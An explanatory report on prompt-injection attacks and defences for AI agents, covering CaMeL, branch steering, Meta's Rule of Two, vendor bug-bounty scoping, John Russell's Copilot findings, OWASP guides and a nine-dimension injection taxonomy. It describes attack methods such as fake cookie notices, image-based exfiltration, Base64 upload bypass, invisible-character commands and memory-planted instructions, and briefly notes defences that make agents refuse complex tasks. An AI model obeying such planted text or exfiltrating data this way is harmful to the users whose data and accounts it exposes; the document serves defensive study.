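Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the planner can't know what will appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out alternatives in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice covers the page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this protection.

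Attackers can also exploit the branches. An advertiser can draw a fake cookie notice inside an advert, and the agent clicks it because its plan includes dealing with cookie notices, which takes it to the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, since the attacker makes the agent take a step that was already in the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that in tests these attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard agents and 89.5% against plain two-model designs, so separating the planner from the screen helped very little. The proposed remedy is to limit each branch in advance, for example by listing the websites it may visit.

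CaMeL's policies are another weak point, because somebody has to write and maintain them. Willison worries about users having to think about security policies, and about users who get so many approval requests that they agree to everything. CaMeL also checks its policies one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. The researchers' extension to CaMeL checks the whole plan before it starts.

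### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A developer can find some dangerous designs without building anything like CaMeL. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is at risk if it combines private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. The test covers only theft, so an agent that passes because it can't send data out could still delete Ana's files on a stranger's instructions.

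Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

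Ana's assistant has all three. Its developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, or B by running it in an account with nothing private in it. The developer could limit C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by requiring Ana to approve each message.

These options are weaker in practice than they look, because a trusted friend may forward a stranger's email and Ana may approve a message without reading it. Meta acknowledges that people may approve carelessly, and says the rule doesn't deal with less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer. Meta also expects some popular uses to be a poor fit for the rule, including background agents, which are meant to run without stopping to ask a person.

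A more basic objection is that the rule depends on developers knowing what their agent can do. The Semantic Kernel hotel finder read untrusted input and searched a list of hotels. It appeared to have only property A, but a flaw in its search tool gave an attacker control of the computer. In the .NET version, developers might not have counted the file-copying function because nobody had meant to offer it to the model. Copilot couldn't send email, yet EchoLeak got data out through an image. The rule is useful for choosing a design, but somebody still has to check that the software matches it.

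Meta lets an agent change its combination of properties during a session. It could browse the internet first, for example, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, offers a way to check such arrangements with computer-verified proofs. He compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. If $L$ is the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart, the agent is *relatively secure* when

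$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference})$$

In other words, an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't have learned from the agent's normal work. If an assistant already sends Ana's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar causes no new leak, but one that also obtains a password reset code does.

Under this definition, the timing of a restriction matters. If an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send, an injection in the email can send the secret before the restriction takes effect. Removing the ability after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret is still too late if its memory already held something private. Dongol proves that an agent is secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes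 that each injection can make only one call. By this reasoning, Meta's browsing example is safe only if the agent starts with nothing private in its memory.

Approvals can fail in a similar way. Suppose Ana approves a reply, and the software then allows the next email, whatever it contains. An injection can use that approval to send her private data instead. Approving the exact message and recipient prevents this, but an attacker who can time the emails may still learn whether a private value matches the approved text.

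The proofs cover agents that fix their plan in advance, but not agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. Dongol also points out that software would count as secure if it blocked every tool call, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### Use in late 2026

Companies have published a lot of advice on these designs but little about how many of their products follow it. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to assume that anything an agent reads may be hostile, and never to let such text authorise a consequential action on its own. It calls instructions to the model a weak defence. In its example, text in a code repository tells a coding agent to install unapproved software and switch off a security test. The repository's own rules should block both changes, and the agent should be able to propose a fix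 but not put it into use.

This is much closer to the NCSC's position than OpenAI's article on Atlas was eight months earlier, though the guide is advice to customers and doesn't show what they do. Atlas had some simpler restrictions by December 2025, including confirmation requests and a mode that lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts.

CaMeL seems to be used mainly in research. Tallam and Miller described it in 2025 as a promising prototype, and the studies from September and October 2026 tested it in benchmarks and experimental set-ups. Its use is probably limited in large part because it needs a plan written in advance, and people buy agents largely for tasks that nobody can plan that way. Wang and colleagues also found that defences which control an agent's actions often made it refuse complex tasks or cost up to three times as much to run.

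## How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI decide which attacks count as vulnerabilities

When an outsider reports an attack that gets past an application's defences, the vendor has to decide whether it is a security flaw, how urgent it is and whether to pay for the report. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI publish their rules for these decisions. All three judge a prompt injection mainly by what it does to a victim. The same injected text can therefore be a critical vulnerability in an assistant that sends email but not count as a vulnerability in one that only writes summaries.

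### Microsoft: whose data, and how many clicks

Microsoft's security response centre sorts reports with a severity table called a "bug bar". *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a version for AI. In the June 2026 version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. An injection that only influences the model's output gets no severity rating, and Microsoft assesses it separately as a content-related issue, if at all.

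The attack technique hardly affects the rating. Microsoft uses the same scale for inputs altered slightly to cause model mistakes, such as an image changed so that a classifier mislabels it. Data theft is a natural choice for the top of the scale because Microsoft (2025) describes it as one of the most widely demonstrated results of indirect injection.

The number of clicks an attack needs is a rough measure of its danger. EchoLeak needed no click, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question, and it is unclear from the table whether an ordinary question counts as interaction. Microsoft's very high severity score for EchoLeak suggests that it doesn't. Reprompt and SearchLeak needed one click, which makes them Important under the table's wording. But the link was a genuine Microsoft one, so even a careful user had little reason to hesitate. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack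 is to carry out, and could use that to adjust its rating in such cases.

Extracting an application's system prompt is "not considered to be a vulnerability", no matter how the attacker does it. Extracting another user's input is rated Important if the input is confidential.

Microsoft decides whether to investigate a content-related issue based on how detailed the model's answer is, how available the information already was, and how the user interacted with the model. For example, it investigates instructions for misusing chemical or biological agents only if they contain information that isn't readily available to the public. So a jailbreak can be in scope, but Microsoft doesn't give it a severity rating.

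Microsoft also runs a bounty programme for Copilot. Its reward table lists payments of up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", a category that includes prompt injection in the bug bar.

### Google: a change to the victim's account

Google published its first criteria for AI bugs in October 2023. It accepted injections that victims couldn't see and that changed the state of their accounts or property. It also accepted injections into tools whose answers are used to make decisions directly affecting users. It excluded getting a product to write forbidden or false content "in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as the example. Google accepted reports of an extracted system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information, a narrower exclusion than Microsoft's.

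Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts over 140 reports in the first year and more than $50,000 in rewards. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same share as in Google's bounty programmes overall. The article also gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

- They usually affect only the session of the person who types them, which makes their effect on users hard to assess.
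- Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing all of them may be impossible.

The first reason applies when a chatbot insults the person who provoked it, but not when it gives weapons instructions, because the victims would be people outside the session. Anthropic partly solved the problem of duplicates in its tests of Constitutional Classifiers by paying for a method that could get the model to answer a fixed set of questions, rather than for individual prompts.

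The third reason applies to prompt injection too, since nobody can list every sentence that might hijack an agent. Yet Google pays for reports of injections that harm a victim, probably because the repair is different. If an injection makes an agent email a stranger, Google can block that action however the injection is worded. When a jailbreak produces forbidden text, there is often nothing to block except the text itself, so the remedy is more training or a better classifier.

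*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announces a separate reward programme for AI. In it, Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products. The buttons record details, such as the model version, that the safety teams need to diagnose problems and to train the whole model over the long term.

Google's 2025 programme excludes direct prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, where the model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the highest rewards are for attacks that alter a victim's account or data and clearly affect security. Such an attack on a flagship product like Search or the Gemini app earns up to $20,000, and stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports.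 Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the maximum to $30,000.

News outlets disagreed about whether Google's bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections were out of scope, although Google excluded only direct ones. TechRadar listed prompt injections among the flaws that qualify. Google's own examples show that indirect injections can qualify. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions one that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In an example from heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, a manipulated calendar entry opens smart shutters.

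### OpenAI: at least half the time

OpenAI already had a conventional security bounty when, on 25 March 2026, it opened a public programme for safety problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack has to work at least 50% of the time. Neither Microsoft's severity table nor Google's 2023 criteria include a minimum success rate.

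OpenAI's programme treats jailbreaks as out of scope. Its programme page describes disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google's reasoning is much the same. OpenAI may still pay for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and specific steps would fix it.

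OpenAI won't pay for jailbreak results such as rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all discount harmful answers that add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere, and so does Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks. In its 2023 criteria, Google applied the same idea to software flaws that free analysis tools can already find.

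### One email under three sets of rules

Suppose each company made a version of Ana's email assistant. A stranger sends Ana an email containing a sentence addressed to the assistant, and Ana asks for a summary. The table shows how each company's published rules would probably apply to several variants of this test.

| What happens | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana types the sentence herself, and the summary ends with a joke about pancakes | No severity rating | Excluded | Excluded |
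| The stranger's email adds the joke | No severity rating | Probably excluded | Probably excluded |
| The email makes the assistant send the stranger the time of Ana's dentist appointment | Critical | Accepted | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
| The appointment leaks only after Ana clicks a link | Important | Accepted | Accepted if it works at least half the time |
| The appointment leaks without a click, but in only 10% of attempts | Critical, unless Microsoft lowers it for difficulty | Accepted if Google can reproduce it | Below the threshold |

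The first two rows have different attackers but nearly the same result, because the joke harms nobody. The stranger's sentence hijacks the model in the second and third rows, but only the third is a vulnerability, because there the assistant can send mail. A company that tested only for reportable flaws could remove that ability and find nothing to report, even though the model would still obey strangers.

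The rules leave some room for judgement. Microsoft's rule covers any data belonging to another user, while OpenAI's refers to sensitive information. Google also has a lower reward category for information that isn't security-sensitive, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post.

The second row is harder to judge if a false phone number for Ana's bank replaces the joke. Nothing leaves her mailbox and her account doesn't change, but she may call a fraudster. FireTail's spoofed calendar entry, which Google declined to fix shortly before the new programme began, was hard to judge for the same reason. Microsoft could treat the false number as a content-related issue, since its list includes false content meant to deceive, but the injection still wouldn't get a severity rating.

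The outcome could also change if the effect lasted, because Google pays for reports of persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. The attack might qualify if the email planted an instruction in the assistant's memory, as the second part of CoSnitch did in Copilot, and every later summary contained the false number.

### What the 50% threshold misses

An attack that works 10% of the time falls far short of OpenAI's threshold. By the formula for repeated attempts used earlier for jailbreaks, it succeeds at least once in ten independent tries with probability

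$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The stranger could send Ana ten emails, but the attempts might not be independent and she might notice them. Sending one email each to many people would be easier. An email that works 10% of the time and goes to 1,000 people has 100 victims on average, twice as many as one that works half the time but goes to 100 people. Sending more email costs an attacker almost nothing, so the success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the total harm.

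The threshold does make reports easier to check. According to Google's first-year article, reviewers who can't reproduce an attack don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only "about once every hundred times". If an attack succeeds 50% of the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. To have a 95% chance, a reviewer needs 29 tries at a success rate of 10%, and about 300 at 1%.

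Making twenty-nine attempts by hand is tedious, but a script can do it easily, so the effort of checking doesn't seem to justify a threshold as high as 50%. OpenAI could instead require enough recorded attempts to show that an attack works more often than some low rate, and base the reward on the expected harm.

The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks with success rates close to it, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts to make. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. Results also change when OpenAI updates the model, so an attack might meet the threshold when the researcher submits it but not when OpenAI checks it.

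The rule may be less strict in practice. The programme page, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post, says high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" are also accepted if the researcher can show the result wasn't a fluke. It is unclear how this fits with the announcement, which says the behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time.

The post calls 50% "far too high of a burden", arguing in part that terrorists would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon. This supports testing rare jailbreaks, but the 50% rule applies to third-party injection, and the programme excludes jailbreaks at any success rate. The better argument is that a single successful injection against an agent can do serious damage, for example by sending out a password.

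OpenAI had paid for six reports when the post appeared, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that the products are robust, but it may also be that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI wants to keep payments down. Without a list of rejected reports, outsiders can't tell how many OpenAI rejected because of the threshold.

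### John Russell's four reports on Copilot

In January 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell publicised four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had refused to treat as vulnerabilities. Two were prompt injections, one direct and one indirect, that revealed Copilot's system prompt. In the third, Russell got around a ban on uploading certain file types by encoding a file in Base64 and submitting it as text, which Copilot could then decode. The fourth was that he could run commands in the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

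Microsoft replied that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the blog HackingPassion. The IT company TecnetOne writes on its blog that Microsoft rejected them because none crossed a security boundary, the effects stayed within the user's own session, and nobody gained unauthorized access to data or privileges.

Some specialists had argued that accepting such inputs was an unavoidable limitation of language models. Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the problem had to be how Microsoft checked its inputs.

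Russell's comparison is a good answer to the claim that nothing could be done, but another product's refusal doesn't show that Copilot's behaviour was dangerous. A product may refuse something harmless, and Claude's protection against invisible characters varied between Anthropic products. HackingPassion adds that Microsoft enabled Claude models by default in Copilot for most business customers on 7 January. If the same model behaved differently in Copilot, the cause would have to be Microsoft's software or instructions, but the two blogs don't say which model Russell was using.

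Microsoft seems to have applied its published criteria correctly to the system prompt, which the bug bar explicitly excludes. According to TecnetOne, OWASP largely agrees that revealing a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains secrets or if the application relies on it to enforce security rules. Microsoft's exclusion, as worded, has no exception for these cases, though Microsoft would presumably treat a password in the prompt as a separate problem.

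The file restriction is harder to judge because neither account gives its purpose. If Microsoft blocks certain files to protect its own servers, bypassing the restriction could matter even within one user's session. It would matter little if the restriction only keeps Copilot from handling formats it can't read well.

Running commands in a sandbox isn't alarming on its own either, since the sandbox exists to run code safely. It would matter if the attacker could escape the sandbox, as one of the Semantic Kernel flaws allowed. Russell's report would have been much stronger with a second step like that, and under the rules, finding one is the researcher's responsibility.

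Microsoft did patch Reprompt in the same month, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported. Reprompt and Russell's findings both involved getting Copilot to do something Microsoft hadn't intended, but only Reprompt had a victim other than the person typing.

Microsoft's position is a reasonable way to decide what needs an urgent patch, but it is an incomplete description of Copilot's security because weaknesses that are harmless alone can become serious in combination. EchoLeak depended on the model following instructions in an email. That behavior would have had no severity rating if it had only made Copilot write a strange answer. A security team that ignored reports of such behavior would lose early warnings, whether or not it paid for the reports.

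### How companies test the attacks they exclude

An attack outside the scope of a bounty programme may still get a lot of attention elsewhere. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but has run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A later campaign, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post, offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions. It lasted about three months and was open only to approved specialists, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

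Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and find objective ways to classify their effects and recognise duplicates. It has also held invitation-only events. One in Tokyo, its first devoted to AI, drew more than 70 reports and paid over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that the new AI programme paid less, $350,000, in its first months in 2025.

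Anthropic has focused a bounty programme on universal jailbreaks, particularly those involving weapons and cybersecurity. The maximum reward has risen from $15,000 in August 2024 to $35,000, according to the forum post.

Private campaigns let companies test dangerous subjects without publishing the results, but the secrecy also makes the testing hard for outsiders to assess. If a campaign finds no successful attacks, the model may have resisted good attackers, or few good attackers may have applied, and outsiders cannot tell which from the published bounty rules.

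Exclusions like Google's and OpenAI's are common. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies, only 48 of which mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Of those 48, 71% included prompt injection in scope, 45% included harmful output, 27% included jailbreaking and 17% included hallucinations. Another 96 companies had no public way to report any vulnerability, though some may rely on their own researchers or hired testers.

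Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents in a public database of AI failures. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. This difference doesn't prove that the vendors have their priorities wrong, because journalists and users supply the incidents, and they are much more likely to notice an offensive answer than a silent theft like EchoLeak.

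Scope can also affect researchers' legal position. Many disclosure policies include a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. A researcher who studies an excluded attack may not know whether the promise applies. Google's rules on prohibited uses of its AI make an exception for educational and scientific work, and Google says this also lets security researchers report problems through the feedback buttons, though it doesn't pay for those reports.

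## The argument for separate testing scopes, and a 2026 study that complicates it

Bounty rules classify attacks that someone has already found, but a company planning a test has to decide beforehand what to look for. It also has to decide whether one test should cover both jailbreaks and design choices such as letting an assistant email anyone. The argument for separating runtime-level from application-level threats rests on five differences, which various people have pointed out for their own reasons.

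### Five differences

Application flaws and model flaws differ in **cause**. The Semantic Kernel hotel finder ran outside text as Python because a programmer wrote code that pasted the text into a command. When a model follows a planted instruction, the cause is what it learned in training, and there is no faulty line of code to find. David C of the NCSC makes this argument in rejecting the comparison with SQL injection, and Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* extends it to web pages, since a browser can tell markup from text. A tester can find the hotel finder's flaw by reading the code, but has to try instructions on a model to learn which ones it will follow.

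The **repair** differs too. Microsoft fixed Semantic Kernel with an update, and customers can check whether they have installed it. A developer who wants a model to resist more jailbreaks has to retrain it or add a filter, then measure how much that helped. Google and OpenAI both give a version of this reason for keeping jailbreaks out of their public bounties. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), for people who test AI systems by attacking them, treats the difference as a way to save effort, since testers who know which problems need a change to the surrounding system can plan their time accordingly.

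OWASP also describes the difference in **result**. A conventional security test might end with a stolen administrator password, which is a clear failure. A model's answers vary, so the tester gets a rate and has to decide how high is too high. In OWASP's example, testers flag a prompt if it works within 15 attempts. That would miss a lot, because an attack with a 5% success rate has only about an even chance of working at least once in 15 independent attempts:

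$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

For prompt injection, OWASP says one success may be enough to indicate a vulnerability, while OpenAI asks for a success rate of 50% in its bounty programme.

The argument about the **owner** is based on what companies can change. Many can't retrain the model they build on, but they control what it reads and which tools it can use. The security firm AppSec Labs therefore gives the builder responsibility for prompt injection. It says the application has to enforce the boundary between instructions and content because the model can't reliably separate them, and a test should establish whether that boundary exists. Willison and Fogel also see prompt injection as an attack on the application, and jailbreaking as an attack on the model.

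The bounty rules depend most on who the victim is. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually sees the result in their own session, while EchoLeak could let an attacker steal someone else's data. OWASP's threat-modelling advice also distinguishes users who attack an application from users who are attacked through it. In one of its examples, a malicious product review puts a phishing link into a summary, and the reader clicks it.

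The trouble is that the five differences don't all divide attacks in the same place. Three cases from earlier sections show this:

| | Jailbreak of a plain chatbot | EchoLeak | Hotel finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Learned behaviour | Learned behaviour and several faults in code | Code |
| Repair | Retraining and filters | Filters and patches | Patch |
| Result | A rate | A rate for the whole attack | A reproducible fault, once the model passes on the text |
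| Owner | Model provider | Mostly the application builder | Toolkit developer |
| Victim | Often nobody in the session | The employee and the company | Whoever runs the agent |

The jailbreak and the hotel finder fall neatly on opposite sides. EchoLeak, an indirect injection, doesn't fall on either.

### Where OWASP puts prompt injection

OWASP has published two guides that divide the testing differently. The Red Teaming Guide has four phases. Model evaluation examines the model in isolation. Implementation evaluation covers the filters and prompt rules around the model, and the documents it retrieves. System evaluation covers the other software and the supply chain. Runtime evaluation covers how people and agents work together, including whether staff trust the model too much. "Runtime" has a different meaning here than in "runtime-level threat".

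Jailbreaks and prompt injection are both in the model phase. Jailbreaks appear again in the implementation phase, and prompt injection appears again in the runtime phase, where testers try to deliver an injection through a human operator. Attempts to recover the system prompt are also in the model phase, even though a system prompt belongs to the application.

Some of this overlap is useful. OWASP recommends checking whether attacks that worked on the model alone still work in the complete system. It also suggests testing content filters with handwritten examples, since getting a model to produce harmful text for the test can waste time. For leaks through images in a model's answer, OWASP recommends both controls on the model's output and a system that cleans up web addresses. It published this advice in January 2025, the month Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft.

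The guide also warns against testing only the model. It says the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot shown at the 2024 Black Hat conference mostly exploited weak permissions for searching company data. A better model wouldn't have fixed those permissions.

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for infrastructure and five for data. Direct and indirect prompt injection are both application tests. According to the security firm SecureLayer7, the application group covers "everything surrounding the model".

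| Attack | Red Teaming Guide | AI Testing Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Model and implementation | No test named after it; the closest is probably goal alignment, a model test |
| Direct injection | Model, and runtime if it goes through a human operator | Application |
| Indirect injection | Mainly implementation, as manipulation of retrieved documents | Application |
| Altered model files | Model and system | Infrastructure, as supply-chain tampering |
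| Data theft | Several phases | Application and data |

So the same organisation treats direct injection mainly as a model problem in one guide and as an application problem in the other. The difference matters if a company buys only part of the testing. A tester who ran only the AI Testing Guide's model tests would skip prompt injection. One who ran only the Red Teaming Guide's model phase would try injections, but without the mailbox and tools that determine how much harm they do.

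OWASP has since added a longer manual, listed on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. It has eight phases, and the security company NeuralTrust says the first is planning and scoping, in which the team agrees on objectives and rules, so testers at least settle the question before they start.

### First place with few recorded incidents

The August 2026 edition of OWASP's best-known publication on the subject, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, again ranked prompt injection first. The top entry on a list of application risks is therefore an attack that exploits how models read text.

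Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time there had been enough data to influence the decision. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

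On the incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten. The weights explain how it could still come first. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 for its votes, $V$, and another for its incidents, $I$, and the total is

$$0.75V + 0.25I$$

OWASP's actual calculation may differ. Under this one, a risk with the highest possible vote score and no incidents scores 0.75. Another risk with the highest possible incident score would need a vote score above two-thirds to beat it, so first place mostly reflects what practitioners think.

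OWASP trusts them mainly because of what it calls a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop injections, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report. Injections can also enter through a growing number of places. Invicti lists images, audio and video, connections to new tools, and stored memory that can carry an injection into later sessions.

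The objection is that the defence effect could explain almost any low number of incidents. One could read a high number as evidence that injection is dangerous and a low number as evidence that defences work, so neither would count against the ranking. The explanation could still be true, but it needs a test. If it is right, products with weak defences should suffer many more injections than similar products with strong ones. OWASP's reasons, as reported, don't include such a comparison.

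There are other possible explanations for the low count. Some thefts may go unnoticed. A database may classify an attack like EchoLeak by its result, the disclosure of private data, rather than by the injection that started it. Attackers may also have easier methods. The incident data isn't a clean measure of real attacks either, since vulnerability databases also record flaws with no known victims, such as EchoLeak.

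The incidents did change other parts of the list. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, since it ranked near the top in the incident data even though voters placed it near the bottom. Excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth to third. In OWASP (2026), an announcement of the new edition, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. That is some support for testing application design separately, though Zenity sponsors the project and sells security for agents.

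Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. This category now includes software that automatically loads outside content named in a model's answer, the flaw that let EchoLeak work without a click. An organisation that tested only the top few risks would test the injection closely but might overlook the automatic image loading.

OWASP's advice for the top risk is to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. OWASP treats the weakness as permanent, which is reasonable, but this leaves much of the defence to the application builder, who did not train the model.

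### Nine ways in which injections differ

Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that an injection can be worded exactly like a legitimate instruction. A 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft's security response centre, starts from the same difficulty.

Their example is a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent asked to summarise the document should not send the report, but an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should. The sender can also matter, since a request for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

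For this reason, the study, which covers only indirect injection, classifies each injection together with the user's task and the system that processes it. PIAtlas, the classification by Damianakis and Psounis, deliberately omits most of that context.

The classification has nine dimensions, each with two categories. Each dimension had to capture something no other dimension fully expresses, and changing its category had to affect which defences work.

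| Dimension | Basic form | More demanding form | What the more demanding form can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | From a source the system distrusts | From a source the system trusts | Restrictions on untrusted text |
| Fragmentation | All in one input | Spread over several inputs | Filters that check inputs one at a time |
| Visibility | Shown to the reviewer | Hidden | A person checking the source |
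| Interpretability | Readable as it stands | Needs translation or decoding | A reviewer or filter that can't decode it |
| Conditionality | Always applies | Applies only if something happens | Trial runs in which it doesn't happen |
| Agent state | No lasting change | Changes memory, settings or skills | Removal of the original text |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to it | Filters that look for text that doesn't belong |
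| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only what the actions or answer contain | Checks on which tools the agent uses |
| User's task | Disrupted | Completed as well | Checks that the agent did its job |

An attack can show up on some of these dimensions and not others. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send a report to her boss, and planted text adds a second recipient. The boss gets the report, and the assistant calls only the tool Ana wanted, so checks on the task and the choice of tool would both miss the attack.

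Memory causes a different problem. A system like CaMeL can limit what an untrusted email makes an agent do when the agent first reads it. But if the email gets a rule into the agent's memory, and the system treats memory as trusted, the agent may later retrieve the rule without the label that marked it as untrusted. Chang and colleagues regard this as a gap in what the defence covers, not an implementation error. The remedy is to control what the agent may store.

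Testers can assign only three of the nine labels mainly from the injected text: fragmentation, interpretability and conditionality. Even interpretability depends partly on the reviewer. Testers need to know what the user asked for to label the topic, intended effect and fate of the user's task, and they need to know the system to assign the source label, visibility and agent state. A model provider that tests injections without an application therefore has to invent most of this context, and its results depend on what it invents.

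### Six real attacks under one name

Chang and colleagues applied the dimensions to six attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real systems.

| Attack | What the user wanted | What the planted text did | Categories that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An agent to deal with an issue in a public project | Made it copy information from private projects into the public one | Related to the task, task completed |
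| Claude skill | To use an installed skill | Gave a command in invisible characters | Trusted source, hidden |
| macOS Terminal | Information about one customer in a spreadsheet | Sent out data about others | Conditional, changes only content |
| Claude computer use | An agent to follow set-up instructions in a PDF | Made it decode and run a destructive command | Needs decoding, related to the task |
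| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A summary of a document about Einstein | Stored a lasting instruction in memory | Conditional, changes agent state |
| Devin, a coding agent | An agent to do research or look into a software issue | Made its files public | Spread over two web pages |

No two of the six have the same set of nine labels, so a tester learns little from the name "prompt injection" alone. The researchers chose the six for variety, so they don't show how common each type is.

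In the GitHub attack, the planted text looked like an ordinary bug report. The user had asked the agent to read the report and act on it, so a rule against following instructions in outside text would have made the agent useless for the task. The agent lacked a limit on its access to private projects while it worked on a public one.

The Terminal attack shows how a model can cause harm just by writing text, without choosing any tool. When the user asked about a customer called Johann, the planted text made the model put information from other rows into its answer as control characters, which terminals use for things like colour and cursor movement. The Terminal program on the user's Mac interpreted these characters and looked up an internet address that contained the data. Testers would have missed the problem if they had only examined the model's tool calls or given Terminal ordinary answers.

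The Copilot attack depended on the user's reply. Copilot wrote the summary correctly, then asked whether it had been helpful. Answering either yes or no stored the malicious instruction, which affected later conversations. Copilot would have passed a test that ended with the summary.

### The untested combinations

The study then looked at nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject. Most focus on injections that are visible, readable, unconditional, contained in one input and without lasting effects. Less common properties appear mainly in benchmarks that specialise in them.

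With two categories in each of nine dimensions, there are $2^9 = 512$ possible types of injection, too many to expect benchmarks to cover. Chang and colleagues looked at pairs of dimensions instead. There are 36 pairs, and each allows four combinations of categories:

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

Nineteen of the 144 combinations, or 13%, appear in none of the benchmarks. Fifteen of these are among the 36 combinations that join two of the more demanding forms, so 42% of that group is missing. Only four of the other 108 are missing.

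The overall figure overstates coverage. A combination counts as covered if a single example appears in one benchmark, and the researchers included several benchmarks precisely because they specialise in rare properties. A defence tested only on AgentDojo would face far fewer combinations. Having many attacks doesn't add much coverage either. LLMail-Inject has over 200,000 distinct attacks by the study's count, but only four attack scenarios. It is still valuable for its varied wording, which these nine dimensions hardly measure.

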